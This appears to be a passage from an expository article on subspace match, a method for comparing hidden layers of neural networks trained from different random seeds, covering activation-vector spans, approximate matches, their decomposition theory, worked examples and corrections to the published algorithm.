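# Subspace match: comparing the hidden layers of two neural networks by the spans of their neurons' activations

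## The question of whether two trained networks represent data in the same way

Subspace match compares two neural networks, at a chosen layer, that share an architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. It measures how far groups of neurons in one network can stand in for groups of neurons in the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* and tried it on image classifiers. They were surprised to find very low similarity at most of the layers they examined, and they left open whether the networks had learned different things or the method measured similarity poorly.

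The answer matters for interpreting networks. If retraining from a new random initialization produces roughly the same neurons, or the same groups of neurons, then a description of one network's internals also applies to the next. Otherwise, researchers have to describe each newly trained network from scratch.

### Layers, neurons and seeds

A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron turns a list of numbers into a single number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). For example, given the inputs 2 and 1, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −3 and bias 0.5 computes the total 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and outputs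 0. Given the inputs 4 and 1, it outputs 1.5. Without a function like ReLU, a single layer could replace a stack of layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces one score per category. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Many of them are convolutional, meaning that a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of outputs called a channel. The studies below count each channel as one neuron.

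Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to reduce its errors on example data. In ordinary classifier training, the examples specify the correct final output but not what a hidden neuron should respond to. A random number generator supplies the starting weights, and a number called the seed determines which values it produces. Training from two different seeds therefore leads to two different sets of weights.

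Accuracy, on the other hand, varies little between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Picard compared 50 seeds of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1%, and the best and worst seeds were 0.5% apart. Networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, where the seed also changed how the training text was batched. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent apart from two outlier runs, but agreement on individual answers settled at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

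### Why position in the layer carries no information

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so we can't compare two networks by pairing the first neuron of a layer in one with the first neuron of the same layer in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose we swap the first two neurons of a layer, moving each one's incoming weights and bias with it, and also swap the weights that the next layer applies to their outputs. Every neuron in the next layer then adds up the same products in a different order. The network's output is the same for every input, although its list of weights has changed.

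A layer of 96 neurons has about 10^150 such orderings, all equally good. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) traces the existence of multiple equivalent best solutions to this symmetry. With ReLU, a neuron can also be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it cancels the change. So a sensible comparison has to ignore the order and scale of the neurons, and the natural way to do that is to look at the neurons' outputs when both networks receive the same inputs.

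### Vectors, spans and distances

Suppose both networks receive the same three images. A neuron's three outputs form a list of three numbers, which we can treat as a vector, that is, as an arrow from the origin to a point in three-dimensional space. This list is the neuron's activation vector. Let two neurons in network A have the activation vectors

a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1, 0).

The span of a₁ and a₂ is the set of all vectors we can make by adding multiples of them. For example, it contains 3a₁ + 2a₂ = (5, 2, 0). This span consists of exactly the vectors whose third entry is zero, so it is a plane through the origin. A set that is the span of some vectors is called a subspace.

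Vectors are linearly independent if none of them lies in the span of the others. Here a₁ and a₂ are independent, but adding (5, 2, 0) makes the vectors dependent without changing their span. The dimension of a subspace is the number of independent vectors needed to span it, which is two here.

Now let two neurons in network B have the activation vectors

b₁ = (5, 2, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0).

Neither b₁ nor b₂ is a multiple of a₁ or a₂, so no neuron in B matches a neuron in A, even after rescaling. But the pairs span the same plane, since a₁ = (b₁ − 2b₂)/5 and a₂ = a₁ + b₂. This matters because a neuron in the next layer receives only a weighted sum of the outputs below it, plus a bias. B's pair can produce any weighted sum that A's pair can produce on these three images, with different weights. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing spans.

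A third neuron in B has activation vector c = (3, 0, 4), which lies outside the plane. The closest point to c in the plane is (3, 0, 0), at a distance of 4. The length of c is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 0.8 of the length. This ratio would be 0 if A's two neurons could reproduce c exactly, and 1 if c were at right angles to every vector in the plane. Dividing by the length keeps the neuron's arbitrary scale from affecting the result. The arithmetic is the same for real activation vectors, which have thousands of entries or more.

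### The search for corresponding neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to find out how much networks trained from different random seeds have in common internally. They trained four networks on ImageNet, each from a different seed, using a slightly modified AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones (in which every neuron receives every output of the layer below). The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They then recorded the neurons' outputs on ImageNet's validation images and looked for correspondences between neurons in the same layer of different networks, first one-to-one, then one-to-many, then many-to-many.

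To find one-to-one correspondences, Li and colleagues used correlation, which is 1 when two neurons' outputs rise and fall in exact proportion and doesn't depend on scale. They paired neurons in two ways. The first matched each neuron in one network with its most correlated counterpart in the other, even if several neurons shared a counterpart. The second gave every neuron a unique partner and maximised the total correlation. In the first convolutional layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The two methods agreed for most neurons, but where they differed, the unique partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. For example, if one network represents human faces with six neurons and the other with five, one neuron is left without a partner. Mutual information, a measure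 that also detects non-linear dependence, gave much the same pairs.

The share of neurons without a good partner rose steeply with depth, then fell somewhat at the fifth layer. The table shows this share and the errors from the one-to-many experiment.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
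| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In that experiment Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. They added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each prediction uses only a few neurons. In the first two layers a penalty of 0.001 barely reduced accuracy. With penalties tuned for each layer, an average of 4.7 neurons were enough to predict a neuron in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second.

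From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues said that they did not fully understand why. The networks may differ there, but the errors suggest that the fitting did not find the best weights. At every layer the error was lower with a small penalty of 0.0001 than with none (0.423 against 0.478 at the fourth layer). A map without a penalty can use any weights the penalised map uses, so an unpenalised fit that had run to completion should do at least as well on the data it was fitted to.

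To find many-to-many correspondences, they used spectral clustering, which treats neurons as points in a graph, links highly correlated ones and cuts the graph where the links are weak. In the second layer, this grouped four neurons from one network with three from another, all of which responded to green objects.

Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. They also concluded that neurons span low-dimensional subspaces that are common to several networks, although the individual vectors spanning them differ. Subspace match builds directly on this second conclusion. The evidence for the conclusion comes mostly from the first two layers, because the one-to-many predictions failed in later layers.

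Later studies have measured more precisely how far neurons match one to one, without settling the question. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, paired neurons between networks trained from different random seeds, using four convolutional architectures. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the correlation under the best pairing ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers. When they replaced one network's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, the range dropped to 0.15 to 0.58, so individual neurons do have something in common across seeds. They found no comparable effect in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The overlap seems smaller in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Under their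 demanding standard, a neuron passed only if its best correlation with a neuron in the other networks exceeded its best correlation with random mixtures of those networks' neurons by more than 0.5. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed.

Theory also links agreement between spans to agreement between individual neurons. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks in which a linear map plus a constant shift carries one network's values onto the other's at two adjacent layers. They prove that if the task makes real use of every neuron in the earlier layer, the neurons there must correspond one to one, up to scale. This is because each ReLU bends the network's response where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove that bend. The exact theorem requires a perfect linear relation at both layers, which real networks almost never have,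 but Yamins and Nayebi also derive approximate versions.

### A neuron as a list of outputs

The second ancestor of subspace match supplied its basic object. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, wanted to say what a neuron's representation is. A neuron computes a function, so a table of its outputs for all possible inputs would describe it completely. Such a table would be infinite, however, and most of it would concern inputs nobody cares about, such as random noise. Raghu and colleagues therefore took the neuron's outputs over a finite set of inputs from the training or validation data. They called this list the activation vector, and they treated a layer as the subspace that its neurons' activation vectors span. (This is different from the more familiar vector that lists all the neurons' outputs for one input.)

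They then compared layers with a variant of canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds the best-correlated pairs of directions in two spans. In one experiment they trained two networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and examined a layer of 512 neurons. Keeping only the 25 leading directions, each a weighted sum of neurons, preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy. Reaching that accuracy with individual neurons, whether random or the most active, required far more than 25. At least in that layer, the useful information was spread over groups of neurons, so matching neurons one to one would have missed much of it.

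Wang and colleagues took the activation vector from this work, noting that Li and colleagues had used it implicitly. They preferred it to a neuron's weights because it describes what the neuron does with the inputs it actually receives. They called the earlier search for groups "somewhat heuristic", especially for one-to-many and many-to-many correspondences. (John Hopcroft was an author of both papers.) Each kind of correspondence had its own technique, with settings that affected the groups it found: the strength of the penalty, the correlation threshold, the number of clusters. Correlated neurons from the two networks can also be clustered together without spanning the same subspace. For example, the four "green" neurons in one network and the three in the other cannot have the same span if each set is linearly independent, because one span then has four dimensions and the other three.

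Wang and colleagues wanted a single definition of a match that would cover both pairs of neurons and groups of any size, and a procedure guaranteed to find everything that met it. They could then test whether two networks trained from different seeds share features neuron by neuron, only group by group, or not at all.

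## From activation vectors to a match between two groups of neurons

The definition of a match starts from a list of d inputs. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, these were images from a validation set, which plays no part in training. If z_v(i) is the output of neuron v on input i, the neuron's activation vector is

z_v = (z_v(1), z_v(2), …, z_v(d)).

With 10,000 images and a layer of 512 neurons, each network contributes 512 vectors of 10,000 entries each.

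We compare a group X of neurons from network A with a group Y from network B. Each group can be anything from a single neuron to the whole layer. Wang and colleagues treat the span of X's activation vectors, written span(X), as the group's representation of the data.

### Exact and approximate matches

X and Y form an exact match if span(X) = span(Y). Two trained networks are unlikely to satisfy such a strict equation over thousands of inputs, so the general definition allows some error. Let |z| be the length of a vector z, and let dist(z, S) be the distance from z to the closest vector in a subspace S. For a tolerance ε that is at least 0 and less than 1, X and Y form an ε-approximate match if

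- dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε|z_x| for every neuron x in X, and
- dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε|z_y| for every neuron y in Y.

In words, the activation vector of every neuron in either group must be close, relative to its length, to some weighted sum of the other group's activation vectors. We can find the closest weighted sum by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error over the d inputs. When ε = 0, each group's activation vectors must lie in the other group's span, so the spans are equal and the match is exact.

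The requirement must hold in both directions. Suppose X contains one neuron, with activation vector (1, 0, 0), and Y contains two, with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Y can reproduce X's neuron perfectly. But (0, 1, 0) is at right angles to everything in span(X), so X can't reproduce it at all, and the groups don't match at any tolerance. If Y only had to reproduce X, a large group in B would match almost any group in A.

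The tolerance ε must be below 1 because every span contains the zero vector, whose distance from z is |z|. With ε = 1, any two groups would match. A neuron that outputs zero for every input lies in every span, so it forms an exact match even with an empty group, whose span contains only the zero vector by convention. ReLU networks can contain such neurons, which count as matched although they carry no information.

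### Two pairs of neurons with the same span

Here are the outputs of two neurons in network A (x₁ and x₂) and two in network B (y₁ and y₂) on four inputs.

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| y₂ | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

No row is a multiple of another, but y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂. Solving these equations for A's neurons gives x₁ = (3y₁ − y₂)/2 and x₂ = (y₂ − y₁)/2. Each pair lies in the span of the other, so the two pairs form an exact match.

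Suppose a neuron in A's next layer has a weight of 3 on x₁, a weight of −1 on x₂ and a bias of −2. Over the four inputs, the weighted sum is 3x₁ − x₂ = (6, −2, 2, 8). Adding the bias gives (4, −4, 0, 6), and ReLU turns this into (4, 0, 0, 6). The weighted sum also equals 5y₁ − 2y₂, so a neuron in B's next layer with a weight of 5 on y₁, a weight of −2 on y₂ and the same bias produces the same four outputs.

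The same substitution works for any two groups with equal spans. Group X's contribution to a next-layer neuron's weighted sum, taken over all d inputs, is a vector in span(X). If Y has the same span, some choice of weights on Y's neurons gives exactly the same vector, and the reverse also holds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the next layer receives essentially the same information from either group.

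In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) state the same fact for a whole layer. An invertible linear transformation mixes the layer's neurons in a way that can be reversed. If we apply one to the layer and apply the reverse mixing to the next layer's weights, the network's output stays the same.

### Reading the tolerance as an angle

One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked how to interpret the size of ε. It is the sine of the largest angle that a match allows between an activation vector and the other group's span. The closest vector in the span to an activation vector z is its perpendicular projection p, and the error r = z − p is at right angles to p. So z is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and the sine of the angle between z and the span is |r|/|z|. The definition of a match compares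 this ratio with ε.

Pythagoras' theorem gives |z|² = |p|² + |r|², so the other group explains at least a fraction 1 − ε² of the squared length of z.

| Tolerance ε | Largest angle | Smallest share of squared length explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 99% |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 91% |
| 0.5 | 30° | 75% |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 51% |

In the example above, the angle between x₁ and y₁ is about 25° and the angle between x₂ and y₂ is about 21°. At a tolerance of 0.5, each pair is a match on its own. At 0.3, neither pair matches, and only the four neurons together form a match. So the tolerance affects whether we describe two layers as similar neuron by neuron or only group by group.

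For single neurons, a tolerance of ε = 0.5 is stricter than a correlation threshold of 0.5. A one-to-one match at this tolerance needs a cosine of at least 0.87 between the two activation vectors, and for vectors whose entries average zero, the cosine is the correlation. In their earlier search for one-to-one partners, Li and colleagues counted the neurons with no partner correlated above 0.5. That threshold corresponds to an angle of 60°, or a tolerance of about 0.87.

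The share of squared length explained is similar to R², the usual measure of fit in linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues compare layers using R², the fraction of the variance in one layer's outputs that weighted sums of the other layer's neurons explain. They compute it over the whole layer, so a good fit for some neurons can make up for a poor fit for others, whereas every neuron in a match must pass the threshold individually. At ε = 0.5, at least 75% of each neuron's squared length must be explained. Kornblith and colleagues also subtract each neuron's mean output before fitting, which Wang and colleagues' definition does not do.

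### Convolutional layers

Because a channel produces a grid of outputs for every image, Wang and colleagues flatten each grid into a list and join the lists from all the images. With 10,000 images and a 16 × 16 grid, this gives 2.56 million entries per channel. They then randomly sample as many entries as there are images and use these as the activation vector. They repeat the draw several times and average the resulting similarities. Each draw has to use the same positions in the same images for every channel in both networks so that the entries correspond.

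This procedure treats each position in an image as an additional input. Raghu and colleagues had already explained that this makes sense when comparing the same layer in both networks, because each position receives its own patch of the image, and that patch is the same in both networks.

The argument from weighted sums also carries over. A neuron in the next convolutional layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all channels over a small neighbourhood, typically 3 × 3 positions. If a channel in A equals a fixed weighted sum of B's channels at every position, we can substitute that sum at each of the nine positions. The substitution fails if the two layers are separated by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, because the largest value of a weighted sum is generally not the weighted sum of the largest values. The VGG image classifiers that Wang and colleagues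 tested use max pooling, so the argument holds only loosely for a few of their layers.

### What the two networks must have in common

The comparison requires the i-th entry of every activation vector to refer to the same input, so both networks must process the same inputs, and we must list their outputs in the same order. Reordering the inputs the same way for both networks doesn't affect the comparison.

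The two layers don't need to have the same number of neurons. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the method can handle representations of different dimension. A group of three neurons can match a group of two exactly if the activation vectors of the three are linearly dependent. The layers don't need to be at the same depth either, because, as Wang and colleagues point out in a footnote, the definition applies to any two sets of neurons.

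This freedom is harder to use with convolutional layers, because two layers at different depths often have grids of different sizes, so their positions do not correspond. Raghu and colleagues suggest treating each position in each channel as a separate neuron with one entry per image. A layer with 64 channels and a 16 × 16 grid then has 16,384 neurons instead of 64, so the comparison needs far more images.

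Wang and colleagues nevertheless compared only networks with identical architectures. To understand what networks learn, they chose what they called a "simpler problem", whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations. When the architecture and training data are the same, any difference between the learned representations comes from the seed; if the architectures also differed, low similarity could be due to depth or width. It is also clear which layers to compare, because each layer has a counterpart in the other network with the same number of neurons and, in convolutional layers, the same grid.

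### Signals that the next layer can receive but may not use

The argument from weighted sums concerns only what the next layer could receive. In the four-input example, a neuron in B's next layer could reproduce its counterpart's outputs by using weights of 5 and −2, but training may not produce those weights. The match would still be exact even if B's next layer put a weight of zero on both y₁ and y₂.

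This kind of comparison rests on the premise that if a weighted sum of a layer's outputs can recover some information, the next layer can readily access it, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) describe in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They treat this only as a possible, and perhaps imperfect, guide to what the layer does in the network.

The guide can fail even in very simple networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU, and derive equations for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error. They show that networks with the same hidden representation can compute different functions, because the weights after the hidden layer may differ, and that networks with different hidden representations can compute the same function. In one example,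 the network has to link items to their positions in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues choose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves the task.

Linear probes give evidence from trained networks. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's outputs that researchers fit to predict some property of the input. A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of sum before applying ReLU, so a successful probe shows that the information is available to that layer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a layer can contain leftover information that later computation never accesses.

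*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but those parts had no causal effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the corresponding parts did affect the answer, though probes could read the count from them only weakly.

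*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe weights most with the features the model's behaviour is sensitive to. The two sets overlapped only weakly. Removing shared features changed the model's output far more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

None of these studies used subspace match, but they matter for interpreting its results. Two groups of neurons may match because they carry the same signals, even if one network doesn't use them, and may fail to match because of signals that neither network uses.

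The strength of a signal also matters. Kornblith and colleagues accept that the next layer's weights can undo any reversible mixing of neurons, but point out that such mixing affects training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. In simple linear models, it learns first from the directions in which the inputs vary most. Two layers can have equal spans even if a signal is strong in one and faint in the other, but the next layer may then learn to use the signal in only one of the networks.

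Two groups of neurons can match approximately even when one lacks a faint signal present in the other. Suppose A has two neurons with activation vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and B has one neuron with their sum, (20, 1, 1). B's neuron lies exactly in the span of A's pair, and each of A's neurons is only about 7% of its length away from B's span, so the groups match at a tolerance of 0.1. A's next layer can subtract one neuron from the other to get (0, 1, −1), which distinguishes the second input from the third. B's neuron outputs 1 on both of these inputs, so no weight on it can distinguish them. The tolerance limits the error for each neuron, but not for the weighted sums that the next layer might form.

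### The missing bias

The definition of the measure also departs from its rationale. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues say that two groups learn essentially the same representation if their activations differ by an affine transformation, that is, by a mixing of neurons plus constant shifts. The next layer can undo a constant shift with its bias. A bias adds the same number on every input, so over all d inputs it adds a multiple of the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1). But the definition uses only the span of the neurons' activation vectors, which need not contain the constant vector.

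Suppose a neuron in A has the activation vector x = (0, 1, 2) and a neuron in B has y = (3, 2, 1), so that y = 3 − x on every input. If A's next layer computes wx + b, B's next layer can compute the same value from y with weight −w and bias b + 3w. But the angle between the two activation vectors is about 61°, so the neurons don't match at a tolerance of 0.5, or even 0.8.

One simple remedy is to centre the activation vectors by subtracting each neuron's mean output, which turns x into (−1, 0, 1) and y into (1, 0, −1). These have the same span, so the neurons match exactly. Another is to add the constant vector to both spans, which gives the same result for exact matches. Kornblith and colleagues centre activations before comparing them, as do Harvey and colleagues, who note that constant shifts don't affect the accuracy of a linear readout with its own bias term. Without centring, subspace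 match can miss a correspondence, as it does here. It can also overstate one, because ReLU outputs are never negative and a large shared mean can bring two otherwise unrelated activation vectors close together.

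## How matches are structured and how they are found

Two layers of 512 neurons have 2^1024 possible pairs of neuron groups, one from each layer, so no computer could test every pair for a match. Wang and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary because there is always one largest match, and every match is a union of matches that cannot be split further.

### The maximum match

If (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) are both matches at tolerance ε, then merging the two groups from network A and the two groups from network B gives another match at the same tolerance, (X₁ ∪ X₂, Y₁ ∪ Y₂). The activation vector of each neuron in X₁ is within ε of span(Y₁). Since the span of Y₁ ∪ Y₂ contains span(Y₁), the vector is at least as close to the larger span. The same argument applies to the neurons in X₂, Y₁ and Y₂.

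The union of all matches is therefore also a match, called the maximum match and written (X*, Y*). It is unique because it contains every other match. It always exists, because two empty groups count as a match, but it may contain no neurons. Raising the tolerance can enlarge it but never shrink it, since any match at a low tolerance is still a match at a higher one.

If the two layers have N_A and N_B neurons, and |X*| and |Y*| are the numbers of neurons in the maximum match, the maximum matching similarity is

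s(ε) = (|X*| + |Y*|) / (N_A + N_B).

The similarity ranges from 0 to 1. Klabunde and colleagues point out that, unlike related measures, it aligns the two layers only implicitly, because it doesn't fit a map from one layer to the other and use the map's error as the score. Each neuron counts either fully or not at all, so a neuron just outside the tolerance adds nothing, just like a neuron whose activation vector is orthogonal to all those in the other network. The similarity counts neurons rather than dimensions, so three matched neurons with proportional activation vectors add three to the total, although they span only one dimension.

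### Simple matches

We can't tell from the similarity which neurons correspond to which. In the earlier four-input example, the similarity is 1 both at a tolerance of 0.5, where the neurons match in pairs, and at 0.3, where they match only as a group of four.

To capture this difference, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as a non-empty match that is not a union of smaller matches. The example has two simple matches at 0.5 and one at 0.3. They prove that every match is a union of simple matches (the Decomposition Theorem). A match that isn't simple is a union of smaller matches, and any of these that aren't simple can be split in the same way. Each split produces matches with fewer neurons, so the process must end, and it can only end when all the pieces are simple.

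This resembles factoring a whole number into primes, except that the pieces can overlap, and one can even lie inside another. Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs:

x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1), y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (1, 1).

The neurons x₁ and y₁ match because they have the same activation vector. The pairs {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂} also match, since each pair spans the whole plane. At any tolerance below about 0.707 (the sine of 45°), these are the only non-empty matches. Removing the smaller match from the larger one leaves x₂ and y₂, which are 45° apart and don't match. The vector y₂ equals x₁ + x₂, so it can't be expressed using x₂ alone. The difference of two matches therefore need not be a match, and we can't set aside the neurons we have already matched and analyse the rest separately.

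Both matches in this example are simple. The four-neuron match is not a union of smaller matches, because the only smaller match leaves out x₂ and y₂. A simple match of four neurons can therefore contain a one-to-one correspondence.

### Exact matches between independent neurons

Matches have the simplest structure when the tolerance is zero and each layer's activation vectors are linearly independent. In that case, if (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) are matches between layers A and B, their intersection (X₁ ∩ X₂, Y₁ ∩ Y₂) is also a match. If a neuron x is in both X₁ and X₂, its activation vector is a weighted sum of the vectors in Y₁ and also a weighted sum of the vectors in Y₂. Because B's vectors are independent, the two sums must be the same, so only neurons in both Y₁ and Y₂ can have non-zero weights. The activation vector of x therefore lies in the span of Y₁ ∩ Y₂. The same argument applies from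 B to A.

For any neuron v in the maximum match, we can now intersect all the matches that contain v. The result is the smallest match containing v, which Wang and colleagues call the v-minimum match. The simple matches are exactly these smallest matches:

- The smallest match containing v is simple. If it were a union of smaller matches, one of them would contain v.
- Every simple match is the smallest match of one of its neurons. It is the union of the smallest matches of all its neurons, and since it is not a union of smaller matches, one of those must be the whole of it.

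There are therefore at most as many simple matches as there are matched neurons in the two networks combined. For exact matches, the bound is half that, because groups with equal spans and linearly independent activation vectors have equal numbers of neurons, and Wang and colleagues show that only one network's neurons then need to be counted. For example, two layers of 512 neurons each have at most 512 simple exact matches.

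Independence is essential. Another of their examples has three neurons per network but only two inputs:

x₁ = (0, 1), y₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = y₂ = (1, 1), x₃ = y₃ = (1, −1).

The groups {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂} both span the plane, and so do {x₁, x₃} and {y₁, y₃}. The intersection of these two matches contains only x₁ and y₁, which are at right angles. So x₁ has no single smallest match, and the full set of six neurons can be decomposed into either the first match and the pair x₃ and y₃, or the second match and the pair x₂ and y₂.

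If the neurons' activation vectors are not linearly independent, the number of simple exact matches can also grow faster than any fixed power of the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues prove this with a construction that has far more neurons than dimensions for their activation vectors to span. With 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the vectors can be independent, although duplicate neurons or neurons that always output zero would make them dependent.

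### What a tolerance changes

With a tolerance above zero, unions and decompositions work as before, but intersections can fail even if each network's activation vectors are mutually orthogonal.

Wang and colleagues prove this with a family of examples, the following being the case of four neurons per network. In network A, neuron xᵢ outputs 1 on input i and 0 on the other inputs. Network B has these neurons:

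| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.930 | −0.212 | −0.212 | −0.212 |
| y₂ | 0.212 | 0.930 | 0.212 | −0.212 |
| y₃ | 0.212 | −0.212 | 0.930 | 0.212 |
| y₄ | 0.212 | 0.212 | −0.212 | 0.930 |

Each yᵢ is close to xᵢ but leans slightly towards or away from A's other three neurons. If we compare xᵢ with yᵢ alone, the distance is 0.37 of the length, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.3. Adding any second pair reduces the distance to 0.30, just within the tolerance. So any two of the four pairs form a match, but no single pair does. That gives six simple matches, three of which contain x₁. The match on pairs 1 and 2 and the match on pairs 1 and 3 share only pair 1, which is not a match.

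In the general version with n neurons per network, every choice of half the pairs is a simple match. There are 12,870 such choices for n = 16 and about 5 × 10^152 for n = 512. The construction works for any tolerance above 0 and below 1/3. It shows that the definition allows this many simple matches, but it uses negative outputs, which ReLU never produces, so it doesn't show what happens in a typical image classifier.

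A neuron v can therefore have several minimal matches, which are matches that contain v but no smaller match containing v. Wang and colleagues prove that the simple matches are exactly the minimal matches of the neurons in the two networks. The proof is the same as for exact matches, with "a minimal match" in place of "the smallest match".

Two conditions together restore uniqueness:

- **Strong linear independence.** No activation vector is zero, and if we take any two groups with no neuron in common from the same network, the angle between their spans is at least θ.
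- **Stability.** For every neuron and every group in the other network, the distance from the neuron's activation vector to the group's span, as a fraction of the vector's length, is either at most ε or greater than λε, where λ = 1 + 2/sin θ.

To see why these are enough, suppose x belongs to two matches. Measuring all distances as fractions of x's length, some weighted sum p of the neurons in Y₁ and some weighted sum of the neurons in Y₂ are both within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. Let q be the part of p that comes from neurons in Y₁ but not in Y₂. Since q lies within 2ε of span(Y₂) and makes an angle of at least θ with it, the length of q is at most 2ε/sin θ. Removing q from p leaves a weighted sum of neurons in both Y₁ and Y₂, at a distance of at most ε + 2ε/sin θ = λε from x. Stability rules out distances between ε and λε, so the distance from x to the span of the shared neurons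 must be at most ε. Intersections of matches are therefore matches, and each matched neuron has exactly one minimal match.

The conditions are strict. The smallest possible λ is 3, when θ = 90°, and at θ = 30° it is 5. With a tolerance of 0.1 and θ = 30°, no distance may fall between 0.1 and 0.5. If a group in B grows one neuron at a time until it can reproduce x, the distance starts at 1, for the empty group, and must drop from above 0.5 to 0.1 or less when a single neuron joins.

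The starting distance of 1 also limits the tolerance, because stability must hold for the empty group too. This requires λε to be below 1, which is impossible once ε reaches 1/3. The theorem therefore never applies at a tolerance of 0.5, one of the values Wang and colleagues used in their experiments. At lower tolerances, checking stability directly would require testing every group of neurons in each layer, or 2^512 groups for a layer of 512 neurons.

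### Finding the maximum match

Algorithm 1 finds the maximum match by deletion. It starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeats two steps:

1. Delete every neuron in A that is too far from the span of B's remaining neurons.
2. Delete every neuron in B that is too far from the span of A's remaining neurons.

It stops when a full round deletes nothing.

The algorithm never deletes a neuron that belongs to the maximum match. Such a neuron is within the tolerance of the span of its partners in the other network. As long as those partners remain, the span of all the remaining neurons in that network contains the partners' span, so the neuron passes the test. When the algorithm stops, every remaining neuron has passed the test, so the remaining neurons form a match. This match contains the maximum match, so it is equal to it.

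Every round except the last deletes at least one neuron, so two layers of 512 neurons each need at most 1,025 rounds. Each round involves one least-squares problem per neuron. With 10,000 inputs, and with the calculation for each span shared across neurons, a round takes roughly ten billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in about a second.

The published algorithm needs two corrections. One is to its test, which compares the distance with ε, whereas the definition of a match uses ε|z|. The two agree when the activation vector has length 1. For a vector of length 100 and ε = 0.5, the published test allows an error of only 0.5% of the length instead of 50%. Dividing every activation vector by its length beforehand fixes this without changing any span.

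The other correction is to the pseudocode by Wang and colleagues, which tests the second network only if it has just deleted a neuron from the first. If the first pass deletes nothing, the algorithm stops without testing the second network. For example, suppose the first network, A, has one neuron with activation vector (1, 0), and the second, B, has two, with (1, 0) and (0, 1). A's neuron passes, so the pseudocode returns all three neurons and a similarity of 1. The correct answer leaves out B's second neuron and gives 2/3. The paper's prose describes the algorithm correctly, repeating both tests until neither finds a neuron to delete. Skipping the second test is harmless in later rounds, because B's remaining neurons have already passed against the same group in A. The mistake can only leave too many neurons in the result, so it cannot make the similarity too low.

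### A shared direction that the algorithm discards

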